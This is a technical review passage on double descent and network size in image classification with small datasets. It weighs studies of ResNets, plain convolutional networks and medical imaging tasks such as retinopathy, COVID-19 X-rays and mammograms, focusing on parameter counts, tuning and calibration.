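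### A repeat in 2026

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained the five-layer network at 13 widths from 1 to 64 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, after replacing 20% of the labels with random ones. They trained each width eight times for 200,000 steps, or about 512 passes through the data, with no augmentation or weight decay. Test loss peaked where training loss first approached zero, at widths of roughly 8 to 14.

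Adding up the layers of this network gives $378k^2+152k+10$ parameters, which matches the 1,558,026 that Nakkiran and colleagues report for $k=64$. The peak therefore lies between about 25,000 and 76,000 parameters, or close to one per training image.

Cheng and Spiegel also trained on entirely random labels. The best any model can do on these is give each of the ten categories a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. At width 14 the average network had a loss of 8.66, so it was confidently wrong about most images. They then averaged the predictions of eight sets of networks sampled with a method that approximates Bayesian inference, which weights each possible network by how well it fits the data and a prior. The loss dropped to 2.30 and the peak vanished. Averaging ordinary networks was less effective. With 20% noise, removing the peak took 32 networks, and with fully random labels, 16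 networks only reduced it.

This fits the account from linear regression, in which a model at the threshold has little choice of exact fits and can end up with a bad one. Each network reaches a different bad fit, so averaging their predictions cancels much of the error. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found that a vote among five networks helps most near the peak.

### Counting parameters for 5,000 images

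Under Belkin and colleagues' rule, the threshold is the number of images times the number of categories, or 25,000 parameters for a hospital with 5,000 images in five categories. A network with one million parameters has 40 times that many, and ResNet-50, with about 23.5 million, has about 940 times that many. The table repeats the calculation for other training sets.

| Training set | Threshold by the rule | One-million-parameter network | ResNet-50 |
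|---|---|---|---|
| 800 images, 5 categories | 4,000 | 250 times | 5,900 times |
| 5,000 images, 5 categories | 25,000 | 40 times | 940 times |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images, 10 categories) | 500,000 | 2 times | 47 times |
| ImageNet (1.28 million images, 1,000 categories) | 1.28 billion | 0.0008 times | 0.02 times |

Fewer images lower the threshold without changing the network, so a small dataset moves a large network further from the peak. The hospital would need about 4.7 million images in five categories to put ResNet-50 on the threshold. The peak is therefore a doubtful explanation if a large network does badly on a few thousand scans. A large network that does worse than a smaller one in this range is evidence against applying the double-descent account to small datasets, and its worse performance must have another cause.

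A hospital is more likely to reach the peak by following the classical advice and shrinking its network too much. The five-layer network at width 8 has 25,418 parameters, almost exactly the threshold for 5,000 images in five categories. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 wouldn't bring a hospital close to that threshold, but designing its own tiny network might.

### How far off the count could be

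The rule of samples times categories assumes that the model matches every output exactly, so with cross-entropy its parameter count can be ten times too high. In the 2026 repeat, the peak came near 50,000 parameters, while the rule gives 500,000. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the number of samples alone as the expected threshold for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and keeps samples times categories for squared loss. If the threshold is one parameter per image, ResNet-50 has 4,700 times as many parameters as the threshold for 5,000 images.

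Shorter training moves the threshold toward larger networks. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for only 60 to 80 passes. A network with 337,050 parameters fitted 90.7% of the training images and one with 814,122 fitted them all, a range that happens to include the rule's 500,000. Johannsen places the peak at 152,082 parameters, but that network fitted only 46% of its training images and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 17.5 points across runs, so the peak looks more like a result of unstable training than of interpolation.

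The peak may not appear on handwritten digits. Johannsen's fully connected networks fitted 10,000 digits perfectly with 27,562 or more parameters, about a quarter of what the rule requires, and test accuracy rose almost without interruption from the smallest network to the largest. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) also reports only the second descent on digits, with error falling faster for larger training sets.

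Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured effective model complexity directly. They trained a network on a few samples. If it fitted them all, they reinitialized it randomly and trained it on a larger sample, repeating this until it failed. To rule out unfinished training as the cause of a failure, they checked that the loss had settled at a minimum and retried with three more random starts. They used no augmentation or weight decay.

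The results depended on much more than the parameter count. Networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than correctly labelled ones. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but fully connected networks could not. Ordinary training in small batches fitted more images than training on the full dataset at each step. Networks also fitted more images from easier datasets. They fitted the most from handwritten digits and the fewest from ImageNet, and they fitted fewer as the number of real categories rose.

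None of these effects comes near a factor of 940. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues also provide a way to check this without counting parameters. Their small Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, fitted 50,000 randomly labelled images, which is ten times as many as the hospital has and a harder task than fitting true labels. Scans could be harder to fit than those tiny photographs, but a hospital can run the same test. If its network can fit its own training images with shuffled labels, it is almost certainly past the threshold for the real ones.

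Heavy regularisation is a more serious complication. Effective model complexity is a property of the whole training procedure, so if strong augmentation or training for only a few epochs keeps a huge network from fitting 5,000 images, its effective complexity is below 5,000, however many parameters it has. A hospital could bring ResNet-50 into the critical regime this way. In most experiments, however, a well-chosen amount of regularisation also lowers the peak.

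### Two ways to meet the peak with few images

A network that ends training far past the threshold may still cross it during training. Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022), in *Frozen Overparameterization*, tested whether this causes double descent with training sets of the size a hospital might have, from fewer than ten images per category upwards. They trained ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 (a 121-layer convolutional network) and a vision transformer for 8,000 passes. In networks pretrained on another dataset, test error was much more likely to rise and then fall during training when the new dataset was large and had wrong labels. With few images, it usually did not rise this way. Networks trained from scratch were less predictable, and DenseNet-121 showed double descent over training time with as few as 640 clean images. A hospital that stops training after a fixed number of passes could therefore stop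 when test error is high, which is a reason to choose the stopping point using validation images.

Small datasets can reach the peak more directly when the pretrained layers are frozen. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a network's final layer with a vote among the nearest training images, measuring distance with the outputs of the last hidden layer. They conclude that double descent arises in the final layer and not in the features feeding into it. A hospital that freezes a pretrained ResNet-50 and trains only a new final layer fits 2,049 coefficients per category, one for each of the 2,048 features plus a constant. With squared loss and no penalty, the peak should fall at 2,049 images, as in linear regression, which is an ordinary size for a medical dataset. For ResNet-18, with 512 features, it should fall at 513 images.

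This is the one common set-up in which the peak falls at the dataset sizes hospitals work with. Dar and colleagues likewise find that the number of frozen layers can determine whether a network is effectively underparameterised or overparameterised, and that test error can show double descent as they freeze more layers. A ridge penalty tuned on validation data is a simple remedy that removes the peak in linear regression.

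### A direct test on chest radiographs

Hatoum's undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, *Examination of the Double Descent Phenomenon in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), reaches a different conclusion about a standard network, DenseNet-121. Hatoum trained it to answer a yes-or-no question about a disease from a chest radiograph, and varied the dataset size, disease, network width and use of pretraining. At some training sizes the network appeared to be critically parameterised, and training it on ten times as many images did not improve it. Hatoum advises medical researchers not to assume that a network is overparameterised just because it has many more parameters than training images.

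The advice is sound, since the count is only a guide, but the diagnosis is hard to accept. Belkin and colleagues expect the threshold for two categories at about one parameter per image, so DenseNet-121, with about seven million parameters, should reach it at around seven million radiographs. A tenfold plateau is also wider than any that Nakkiran and colleagues show for images, where the largest increase in data that brought no gain was fourfold.

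Image classifiers past the threshold normally improve with more data. In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained seven networks of 2 to 58 million parameters on between 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR images, without augmentation or weight decay. Each network improved with every increase in data on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, for example, went from 64% to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhouluo ran each setting once and reported the best test accuracy reached during training, so the study could have missed a plateau that appears only at the end of training.

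Several ordinary causes would produce the same plateau on radiographs. Wrong labels in the test set limit the score a network can reach, however much training data it has, and the network may already be near that limit. Additional images may come from the same patients or scanner and add little. A pretrained network may have most of the features it needs before training on radiographs. If the number of training steps is fixed, a larger dataset means fewer passes over each image, which may leave the network undertrained. A small test set can also hide a real gain of a point or two.

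Measuring training error would help considerably to separate these causes. A critically parameterised network fits nearly all of its training labels when trained to completion, but starts to misfit more of them when the dataset grows. Widening such a network, or averaging several copies of it, should noticeably change test error. If DenseNet-121 still fits all the labels easily after the tenfold increase, the plateau has some other cause.

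Hatoum also finds that diseases that are harder to diagnose, such as COVID-19, shift the interpolation threshold to the right and make the model overparameterised. These two claims conflict if the horizontal axis is model size, because a threshold further to the right means that a network must be larger to fit the data, which leaves a fixed network closer to the threshold or short of it. The claims agree if the axis is the number of training images, but then the same network can fit more images of the harder disease than of the easier one. Other experiments show the opposite. Nakkiran and colleagues find that label noise, their proxy for difficulty, moves the peak to larger networks, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues find that networks can fit fewer images of harder datasets.

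The finding could still be right about these images, because a disease that is hard for a radiologist to detect isn't necessarily hard for a network. If the COVID-19 radiographs came from different hospitals than the normal ones, a network could separate them by a marker or an exposure setting, fit a very large number of them, and look overparameterised for a reason unrelated to the disease.

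## Whether larger networks lose when trained from scratch on few natural images

Double descent predicts that a larger network trained on a few thousand photographs will do at least as well as a smaller one, while the classical view of overfitting predicts that it will do worse. Experiments have produced both results. Differences in training settings probably explain much of the disagreement, because settings that suit one network can lower another's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

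### Small plain networks against ResNet-20

In *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, Brigato and Iocchi (2020) found that small networks did better than larger ones. They cut CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers) down to between 10 and 1,280 images per category, or 100 to 12,800 images in all. On each subset they trained three plain networks with four convolutional layers, differing only in width, and ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. They ran every setting ten times. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, without data augmentation.

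| Images per category | Plain, 27,000 parameters | Plain, 102,000 | Plain, 398,000 | ResNet-20, 273,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 31.9 |
| 160 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 44.7 |
| 320 | 53.9 | 57.7 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| 1,280 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 71.5 |

The widest plain network beat ResNet-20 by 8 to 11 points with up to 320 images per category, and ResNet-20 did better only at 1,280. On the other two datasets, ResNet-20 caught up with fewer images, about 160 per category for clothing and 80 for house numbers. Brigato and Iocchi concluded that low-complexity networks overfit less when data are scarce.

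Brigato and Iocchi's results don't support that conclusion if complexity means parameter count. The plain network with the biggest lead has 46% more parameters than ResNet-20, which they rank as the most complex because it does about twice as much arithmetic per image. Among the plain networks, the one with 15 times as many parameters as the smallest had the highest accuracy at every subset size on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The order was mixed only on house numbers, and only up to 160 images per category.

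The plain networks and ResNet-20 were also trained differently. The plain networks used dropout and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with its default settings. ResNet-20 used no dropout and ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which are usual values for large datasets. Without dropout, the widest plain network's lead over ResNet-20 shrinks to 5–7 points with up to 320 images per category, and ResNet-20 goes ahead at 640.

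Brigato and Iocchi reported the highest test accuracy each network reached at any point in training. This amounts to early stopping with the test labels, which nobody can do in practice, and it hides overfitting that sets in late. Training too long therefore can't alone explain ResNet-20's low scores.

Data augmentation removed much of the gap between ResNet-20 and the widest plain network. With random shifts and flips, ResNet-20 gained up to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Both networks scored 60.3% at 160 images per category, and ResNet-20 was almost 8 points ahead at 1,280. With fewer than 160, the plain network was still 4 to 7 points ahead.

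### Widening a ResNet-101 with two images per category

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) varied the width of a fixed network design. They trained on random subsets of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and two collections of handwritten characters, ranging from a few images per category to the full datasets. For each network and subset, they tried several learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out images, usually 10% of those available. On ImageNet, they trained for 250,000 steps regardless of subset size, so the networks had plenty of time to fit the data.

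The smallest ImageNet subset tested had an average of about 2.3 images in each of 1,000 categories. Even on this subset, a ResNet-101 with four times the usual number of filters per layer did no worse than the standard one. Quadrupling the filters multiplies the parameters by 16, to about 700 million, or about 300,000 per training image.

Widening a network generally improved accuracy with diminishing gains, and the width at which the gains ran out hardly depended on the amount of training data. ResNet-101 needed about 384 filters in its first block, compared with the standard 256, whether it was trained on 10,000 images or 1.2 million. Bornschein and colleagues concluded that a small training set is no reason to shrink a network. They saw no spike at the interpolation threshold, only a kink for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which fits the plateau that Nakkiran and colleagues found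 on clean CIFAR-10 labels.

Bornschein and colleagues conjectured that two networks keep their order of accuracy at every training set size, provided that both are well tuned and far past the interpolation threshold. They found no pair whose accuracy curves crossed by more than the uncertainty between runs. ResNet-20 and the plain networks of Brigato and Iocchi did swap places as the training set grew, but the conjecture does not cover them. It applies only to networks so large that doubling their parameters brings no noticeable gain, and the plain networks were still improving with width.

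### Confidence can overfit when error does not

Whether a large network appears to overfit can depend on whether loss or error is measured. When Bornschein and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on small subsets of ImageNet, the cross-entropy loss on new images rose sharply after the network had fitted its training set, while the error levelled off. Once every training image is classified correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by making the network more confident. This also makes the network more confident in its mistakes on new images, which raises the loss on them.

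Temperature calibration corrects this with a single extra number. A network turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities, and calibration first divides every score by a temperature $T$:

$$P(\text{category } i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which category has the highest one, so the error stays the same. Suppose a network choosing between two categories always gives its choice a probability of 99.75% but is wrong about one image in ten. Its average loss is 0.60. A temperature of 2.7 lowers its confidence to 90%, which matches its accuracy, and the loss falls to 0.33.

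During training, Bornschein and colleagues used the held-out images to fit only the temperature. After calibration, the loss on new images was as steady as the error, even when the network had orders of magnitude more parameters than training images. Comparing a small and a large network by uncalibrated loss may therefore make the larger one appear to overfit even when it classifies just as well. Poorly calibrated confidence still matters when someone, such as a doctor, acts on the predicted probability.

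Error sometimes rose slightly around the point where the network had nearly fitted its training set. Bornschein and colleagues could usually reduce this effect by making the network larger and tuning the learning rate more carefully.

### Large networks without regularisation

In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and VGG19 from random parameters without the usual protections against overfitting (augmentation, weight decay and dropout). Every network ended with zero training error. The table gives their average test accuracy in percent over five runs.

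| Training set | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters | ResNet-101, 42.7 million | VGG19, 140 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, 30 images each | 22.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 100 aircraft models, 67 each | 49.9 | 58.9 | 68.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower, 20 each | 54.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 |
| 196 car models, about 42 each | 20.3 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| 101 mixed categories, 10 each | 27.2 | 32.8 | 39.4 |
| 101 mixed categories, 20 each | 42.3 | 44.0 | 54.4 |

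ResNet-18 never had the highest average, although it should have done best if extra parameters caused overfitting. It beat VGG19, which has more than 12 times as many parameters, on flowers and cars, but the differences on flowers are within the variation between runs. VGG19 was clearly best on aircraft and clearly behind ResNet-101 on birds, so how well a network's design suits the images seems to matter more than its size.

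Linse and Martinetz also trained VGG19 to tell airplanes from motorbikes with only 20 photographs of each. It had 3.5 million parameters per training image and reached about 95% accuracy, with little variation between runs. This is an easy task, and all three networks reached about 99% with more images. But VGG19 has parameter settings that would classify all 40 photographs correctly and nearly every new one wrongly, and training did not end at any of them.

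All three networks did poorly on the harder tasks. An older method with hand-designed image features scored 69.5% on the cars, almost three times ResNet-101's score. Linse and Martinetz used the same learning rates and training length for every network, so the networks in the table may all have scored far below their best.

### How much tuning matters

Linse and Martinetz's networks were far from their best on the bird photographs. Their ResNet-18 reached 22.7% accuracy when trained on the 5,994 images. Brigato and colleagues reached 65.8% with the same design and images, both from scratch, by using augmentation and tuning the training settings. That gain of 43 points is about six times the gap between the best and worst networks in the table's bird row.

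Brigato and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each small dataset, trying 100 to 250 combinations and stopping weak ones early. They trained on about 60% of each dataset and validated on the rest, then retrained with the best combination on all the training images and measured accuracy on a separate test set. The table compares this accuracy with the accuracy from the default learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001. Both columns include augmentation and use ResNet-50, or a wide residual network for the small photographs.

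| Dataset | Training images | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 | 500 | 46.5% | 55.2% |
| Birds | 5,994 | 53.2% | 70.8% |
| Skin lesions | 560 | 57.3% | 64.5% |
| Satellite images | 500 | 83.5% | 90.6% |
| Medieval handwriting | 600 | 48.1% | 70.2% |
| Average | | 57.7% | 70.2% |

The listed settings had learning rates 20 to 145 times lower than the default, weight decay 20 to 630 times higher, and batches of only 8 to 25 images. With these settings, the ordinary network matched or beat nine of ten methods that other researchers had designed for small datasets. Those researchers had often compared their methods with an ordinary network left at default settings.

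In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, which used an earlier version of the benchmark, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The default pair gave about 46% accuracy and the best pair about 58%. The best pairs were close to ones that made training diverge, so a careless search can easily miss them. The 58% is somewhat inflated because the best pair was chosen by its accuracy on the test images.

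Poor tuning probably explains much of ResNet-20's failure in the 2020 comparison. It used the same default learning rate and weight decay that lowered a different residual network's score by 9 to 12 points on 500 small photographs. ResNet-20 trailed the widest plain network by a similar margin. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by retuning ResNet-20.

In one direct comparison of tuned networks on the bird dataset, the larger ResNet-50 reached 70.8% and ResNet-18 reached 65.8%. The test set has 5,794 images, so the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, and the five-point gap is too large to come from test-set sampling alone. This is only one dataset, though, and it is larger than many hospital datasets.

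Tuning becomes unreliable when data are scarce. With 500 training images, the validation set has about 200, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 3.5 points, so the best score among 250 combinations of settings will be partly due to luck. For a network trained with a different loss, the settings that Brigato and colleagues chose by validation scored about five points lower on the test images than the best settings did. To reduce the effect of luck, they ran three separate searches and averaged the results.

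### Depth, width and infinite width

Deeper networks may do worse on small datasets even when wider ones do not. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2021) compared three models that use the same amount of arithmetic per image. With 50 images in each CIFAR-10 category, a 110-layer ResNet scored 43.7%, an 8-layer ResNet with more filters scored 54.6%, and an average of 20 narrow 8-layer ResNets scored 58.1%. Networks of the same family with equal arithmetic also have similar numbers of parameters, so the differences come from how the parameters are arranged. The deep network still did worse with stronger augmentation.

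To explain this, Brigato and Iocchi measured how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. The 110-layer network was more sensitive than the wide one, and the averaged networks were the least sensitive. They suggest that deeper networks tend to learn more complicated functions, which is a handicap when few images constrain them. However, in DenseNet, a design where each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, the deep version did slightly better than the wide one on house numbers.

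Bornschein and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where deeper networks did better. They added up each network's calibrated loss over training sets of increasing size, which gives the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the images and retrains the network along the way. ResNet-152 needed the fewest bits, followed by ResNet-101, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Linse and Martinetz also found that ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-18 in almost all their tests. Depth may have helped because the photographs in both studies were much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels, or because Bornschein and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each network.

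Very wide networks resemble kernel machines, and the match becomes exact at infinite width when training uses squared loss and tiny steps. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) used this equivalence on small datasets, where the computation is feasible. On a standard collection of small, mostly non-image tasks, the infinitely wide networks beat both random forests and the corresponding finite networks.

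On CIFAR-10 subsets with 10 to 640 training images, the infinitely wide convolutional network beat ResNet-34 by about one to three points, and with 1,280 images the two were level at about 49% accuracy. If more width meant more overfitting, the infinite network should have done very badly. But the plain network with 398,000 parameters beat it by 3 to 5 points on most of the subsets that Brigato and Iocchi tried in 2020, and the averaged 8-layer networks beat it by 1 to 6 points.

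### Where the smaller network still wins

In recent studies with small training sets, the smaller network still often does better. Zhouluo trained ResNets of five depths on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-18 scored 64.0%, while ResNet-152, with five times as many parameters, scored 59.1%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where they scored 28.1% and 16.9%. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the five networks scored within two points of each other and ResNet-50 was the best. Size alone doesn't determine the ranking, since the smallest network in the study, which was fully connected, scored only 43.3% on 5,000 images.

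The training settings may have hurt the deep networks. Zhouluo trained every network with the same learning rate for 100 passes over the data in batches of 128. For 5,000 images that is about 4,000 steps, compared with the 250,000 that Bornschein and colleagues used for even their smallest ImageNet subsets. Zhouluo also used no weight decay, while the tuned networks of Brigato and colleagues needed a lot of it. The 11-point gap on CIFAR-100 is too large to be explained by sampling error in the test set, but one run per network isn't enough to tell whether it came from depth itself or from settings that suited deep networks poorly.

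Zhong and Liu (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets*, found a similar disadvantage for larger networks and removed it. Below about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a three-layer convolutional network beat both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. At 100 images, its lead over ResNet-50 was 4.9 points. They then trained the ResNets with some layers randomly skipped and added a penalty for disagreeing with the predictions of the already trained small network. With these changes, both ResNets beat the small network, even at 100 images.

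The ResNets kept the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone can't have caused their earlier losses. But the remedy requires a good small network to imitate, and skipping layers makes a deep network behave like an average of shallower ones. Zhong and Liu therefore show that a large network can avoid such losses on 100 images, but that it needs more elaborate training to do so.

*ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) has a similar crossover on images of light beams distorted by turbulence. A simple convolutional network slightly outperformed ResNet-18 with 25 training images per category, but ResNet-18 was ahead with 50 and 75. These images are very unlike ordinary photographs.

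Even experiments that use identical settings for both networks can mislead. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) compares two fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, one with 5.9 times as many parameters as the other. The larger one had higher test accuracy in only one of four combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. When each network used the combination that gave it the lowest validation loss, the larger one scored 88.77% and the smaller one 88.52%. Neither comparison shows which network is more accurate, because each result comes from a single run and the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.3 points.

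### What a clean test would vary

A clean test would start with one network design and change its width and depth separately. Comparing ResNet-18 with VGG19, or ResNet-20 with a plain network, changes the design as well as the size. The experimenter would tune the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and training length for every network at every training set size, with the same number of trials each time. Bornschein and colleagues come closest, but they searched only over learning rates.

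Experimenters should choose settings using only validation images and keep a large test set for the end. They also need several random subsets of the training data, since a single sample of 500 images can favour either network by chance. The training error would show whether a network had passed the interpolation threshold, and reporting the error alongside the calibrated loss would separate wrong classifications from excessive confidence.

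This test would be manageable. Four widths, three depths and four training set sizes make 48 combinations. With 100 tuning trials and 30 final runs for each, as in much of the benchmark of Brigato and colleagues, the total is 6,240 runs, most of them on small datasets. Repeating the test with a known share of wrong labels would double that, but it would be worth doing because heavy label noise can make a smaller model preferable, and none of these experiments on photographs varied label noise.

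## Whether larger networks lose on small medical datasets

The best-known test of network size on medical images is a 2019 study by Raghu and colleagues. With 5,000 training images, their largest network performed worst when it started from random parameters and best when it started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet.

### Retinal photographs

The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. Doctors grade the disease on a five-step scale, and Raghu and colleagues scored each network on how well it identified cases severe enough to need a specialist. The networks trained on more than 200,000 photographs and were tested on about 70,000, with no patient in both sets.

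They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A network gives each eye a score, and a clinic refers patients whose scores are above some cut-off. A low cut-off refers nearly every diseased eye but also many healthy ones. The curve plots the share of diseased eyes referred against the share of healthy eyes referred at every cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. If three diseased eyes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the network ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 83%. Unlike test error, AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common the disease is.

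Raghu and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with plain networks of four or five convolutional layers and 1.1 to 8.5 million parameters. Trained from scratch on the full set of retinal images, ResNet-50 reached 96.4% and the smallest plain network 95.8%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's top-five accuracy was 18 points higher than that network's, so its advantage on everyday photographs hardly carried over to retinal images.

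Two of the plain networks differ only in width. The wider one has twice as many filters in every layer, which gives it 8.4 million parameters instead of 2.1 million. Its AUC was 95.8%, compared with 95.7% for the narrower one. On a second dataset of 223,000 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions, the wider network did better on two conditions and worse on three. With this much data, width alone made almost no difference.

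Raghu and colleagues then trained three of the networks on only 5,000 retinal photographs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | AUC from scratch | AUC after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Plain, five layers | 8.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Plain, four layers | 8.4 | 93.6% | 93.7% |

When trained from scratch, ResNet-50 ranked 7.8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 6.4% for plain networks a third its size. Pretraining reduced ResNet-50's error by 2.4 percentage points and that of the plain networks by at most 0.3 points.

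### The same network, last and then first

ResNet-50 has the same number of parameters in both columns and can in principle represent the same functions from either starting point, so parameter count alone can't explain the ranking. In the left-hand column, though, the large network does lose on a small medical dataset, as the classical view predicts.

The cause of that loss is less certain. Raghu and colleagues attribute it to the size of ResNet-50, which people typically train on a million images. But ResNet-50 also has ten times as many layers as the plain networks and a different design. Every network used the same standard training settings, without individual tuning. On small sets of photographs, tuning gained far more than the 1.4 points that separate the networks here.

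An experiment by Raghu and colleagues suggests that the problem lay partly in the starting values. They gave each layer of ResNet-50 new random parameters with the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained parameters, which kept the scale of the parameters but discarded what the network had learned. With 10,000 photographs, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% with ordinary random parameters, 94.4% with the rescaled ones and 94.8% with full pretraining, so better scaling alone closed about three quarters of the gap. Rescaling helped the smaller networks less, which they attributed to those networks being much shallower. Poor starting values make a deep network hard to train, which is a different problem from having too many parameters.

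They also found that large networks change less during training than small ones, especially in the lowest layers, even when they start from random weights. After training, ResNet-50's first-layer filters still looked much like their random starting values. Such a network may fit its labels using early features it has barely improved. Copying only the first layer from a pretrained network raised ResNet-50's AUC on 5,000 images from 92.2% to 92.9%, which fits this explanation but leaves most of the gap with a fully pretrained network.

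The right-hand column doesn't show that a large network is safe when trained on only 5,000 images, because the pretrained ResNet-50 had already learned from a million others. A defender of the classical view can argue that the extra data made up for the extra parameters. Later studies of pretrained networks also differ on whether larger models do better. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) reports that shallower ResNets generally did better, while *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models* (2025) found that the largest models did best on its larger datasets.

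### Why ResNet-50's poor start was not a peak

ResNet-50 is very unlikely to have sat on the double-descent peak, because its parameter count puts it far past the interpolation threshold for 5,000 images. The five-layer network has about a third as many parameters and is closer to the threshold, so it should have suffered more if closeness to the peak were the problem.

A network near the double descent peak can stall or get worse as its training set grows, but ResNet-50 trained from scratch improved with each increase, from 92.2% with 5,000 images to 93.3% with 10,000, 95.3% with 50,000 and 95.9% with 100,000.

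Only the training error would show whether these results fit the double-descent account. If ResNet-50 easily fitted all 5,000 labels, its worse performance than the smaller networks is evidence against that account.

### COVID-19 chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, trained networks on 447 X-rays from a hospital in Turin, in some runs with images from other collections added. They compared networks by the diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of catching a case by the odds of clearing a patient without the disease:

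$$\text{DOR}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}\times\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

On one mixed dataset with 414 training images, ResNet-18 scored 122.67, DenseNet-121 86.56 and ResNet-50 73.35. Tartaglione and colleagues called the lower scores a sign of overfitting and advised using smaller networks.

The drop looks large because the odds ratio is very sensitive to each error when errors are few. The test set had 90 images with COVID-19 and 90 without. Eleven missed cases and five false alarms give an odds ratio of 122. Three more false alarms lower it to 74, so three X-rays could account for the whole difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

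DenseNet-121 is also a poor example of a network with too many parameters, since it is deeper than ResNet-18 but has fewer of them.

Tartaglione and colleagues also tested a smaller network, with eight convolutional layers. On the Turin images alone, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.61, against 0.67 for a pretrained ResNet-18. They concluded that using a network smaller than ResNet-18 brought no relevant advantage. If reducing the number of parameters were the remedy for overfitting, it should have helped here, with only 231 training images.

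The score of 122.67 on the mixed dataset, which the larger networks failed to match, partly measures how well a network can tell where an X-ray came from. Half the images without COVID-19 came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, while all the images with it came from Turin, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. ResNet-18's balanced accuracy was 0.91 on the mixed test set and 0.56, close to guessing, on the Turin images.

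### Mammograms

Tsochatzidis, Costaridou and Pratikakis (2019), in *Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis from Mammograms*, compared eight networks on mammogram regions that each contained a benign or malignant mass. One dataset had 400 regions and the other 1,696. The table gives the AUC of six of the networks trained from scratch.

| Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | AUC, 400 regions | AUC, 1,696 regions |
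|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 56.9 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 134.3 | 0.621 | 0.702 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 139.6 | 0.644 | 0.707 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 23.5 | 0.595 | 0.637 |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | 42.5 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 58.1 | 0.596 | 0.609 |

AlexNet came first on both datasets. Tsochatzidis and colleagues describe it as the simplest and shallowest network they tested, and take this as confirmation that larger, more complex networks can't train effectively on so few images. Ranked by parameter count, though, the results would favour large networks. AlexNet has 2.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. On the larger dataset, the three best networks all had more than 50 million parameters, and the two with the fewest, GoogLeNet (10.3 million) and Inception-BN (16.1 million), came last.

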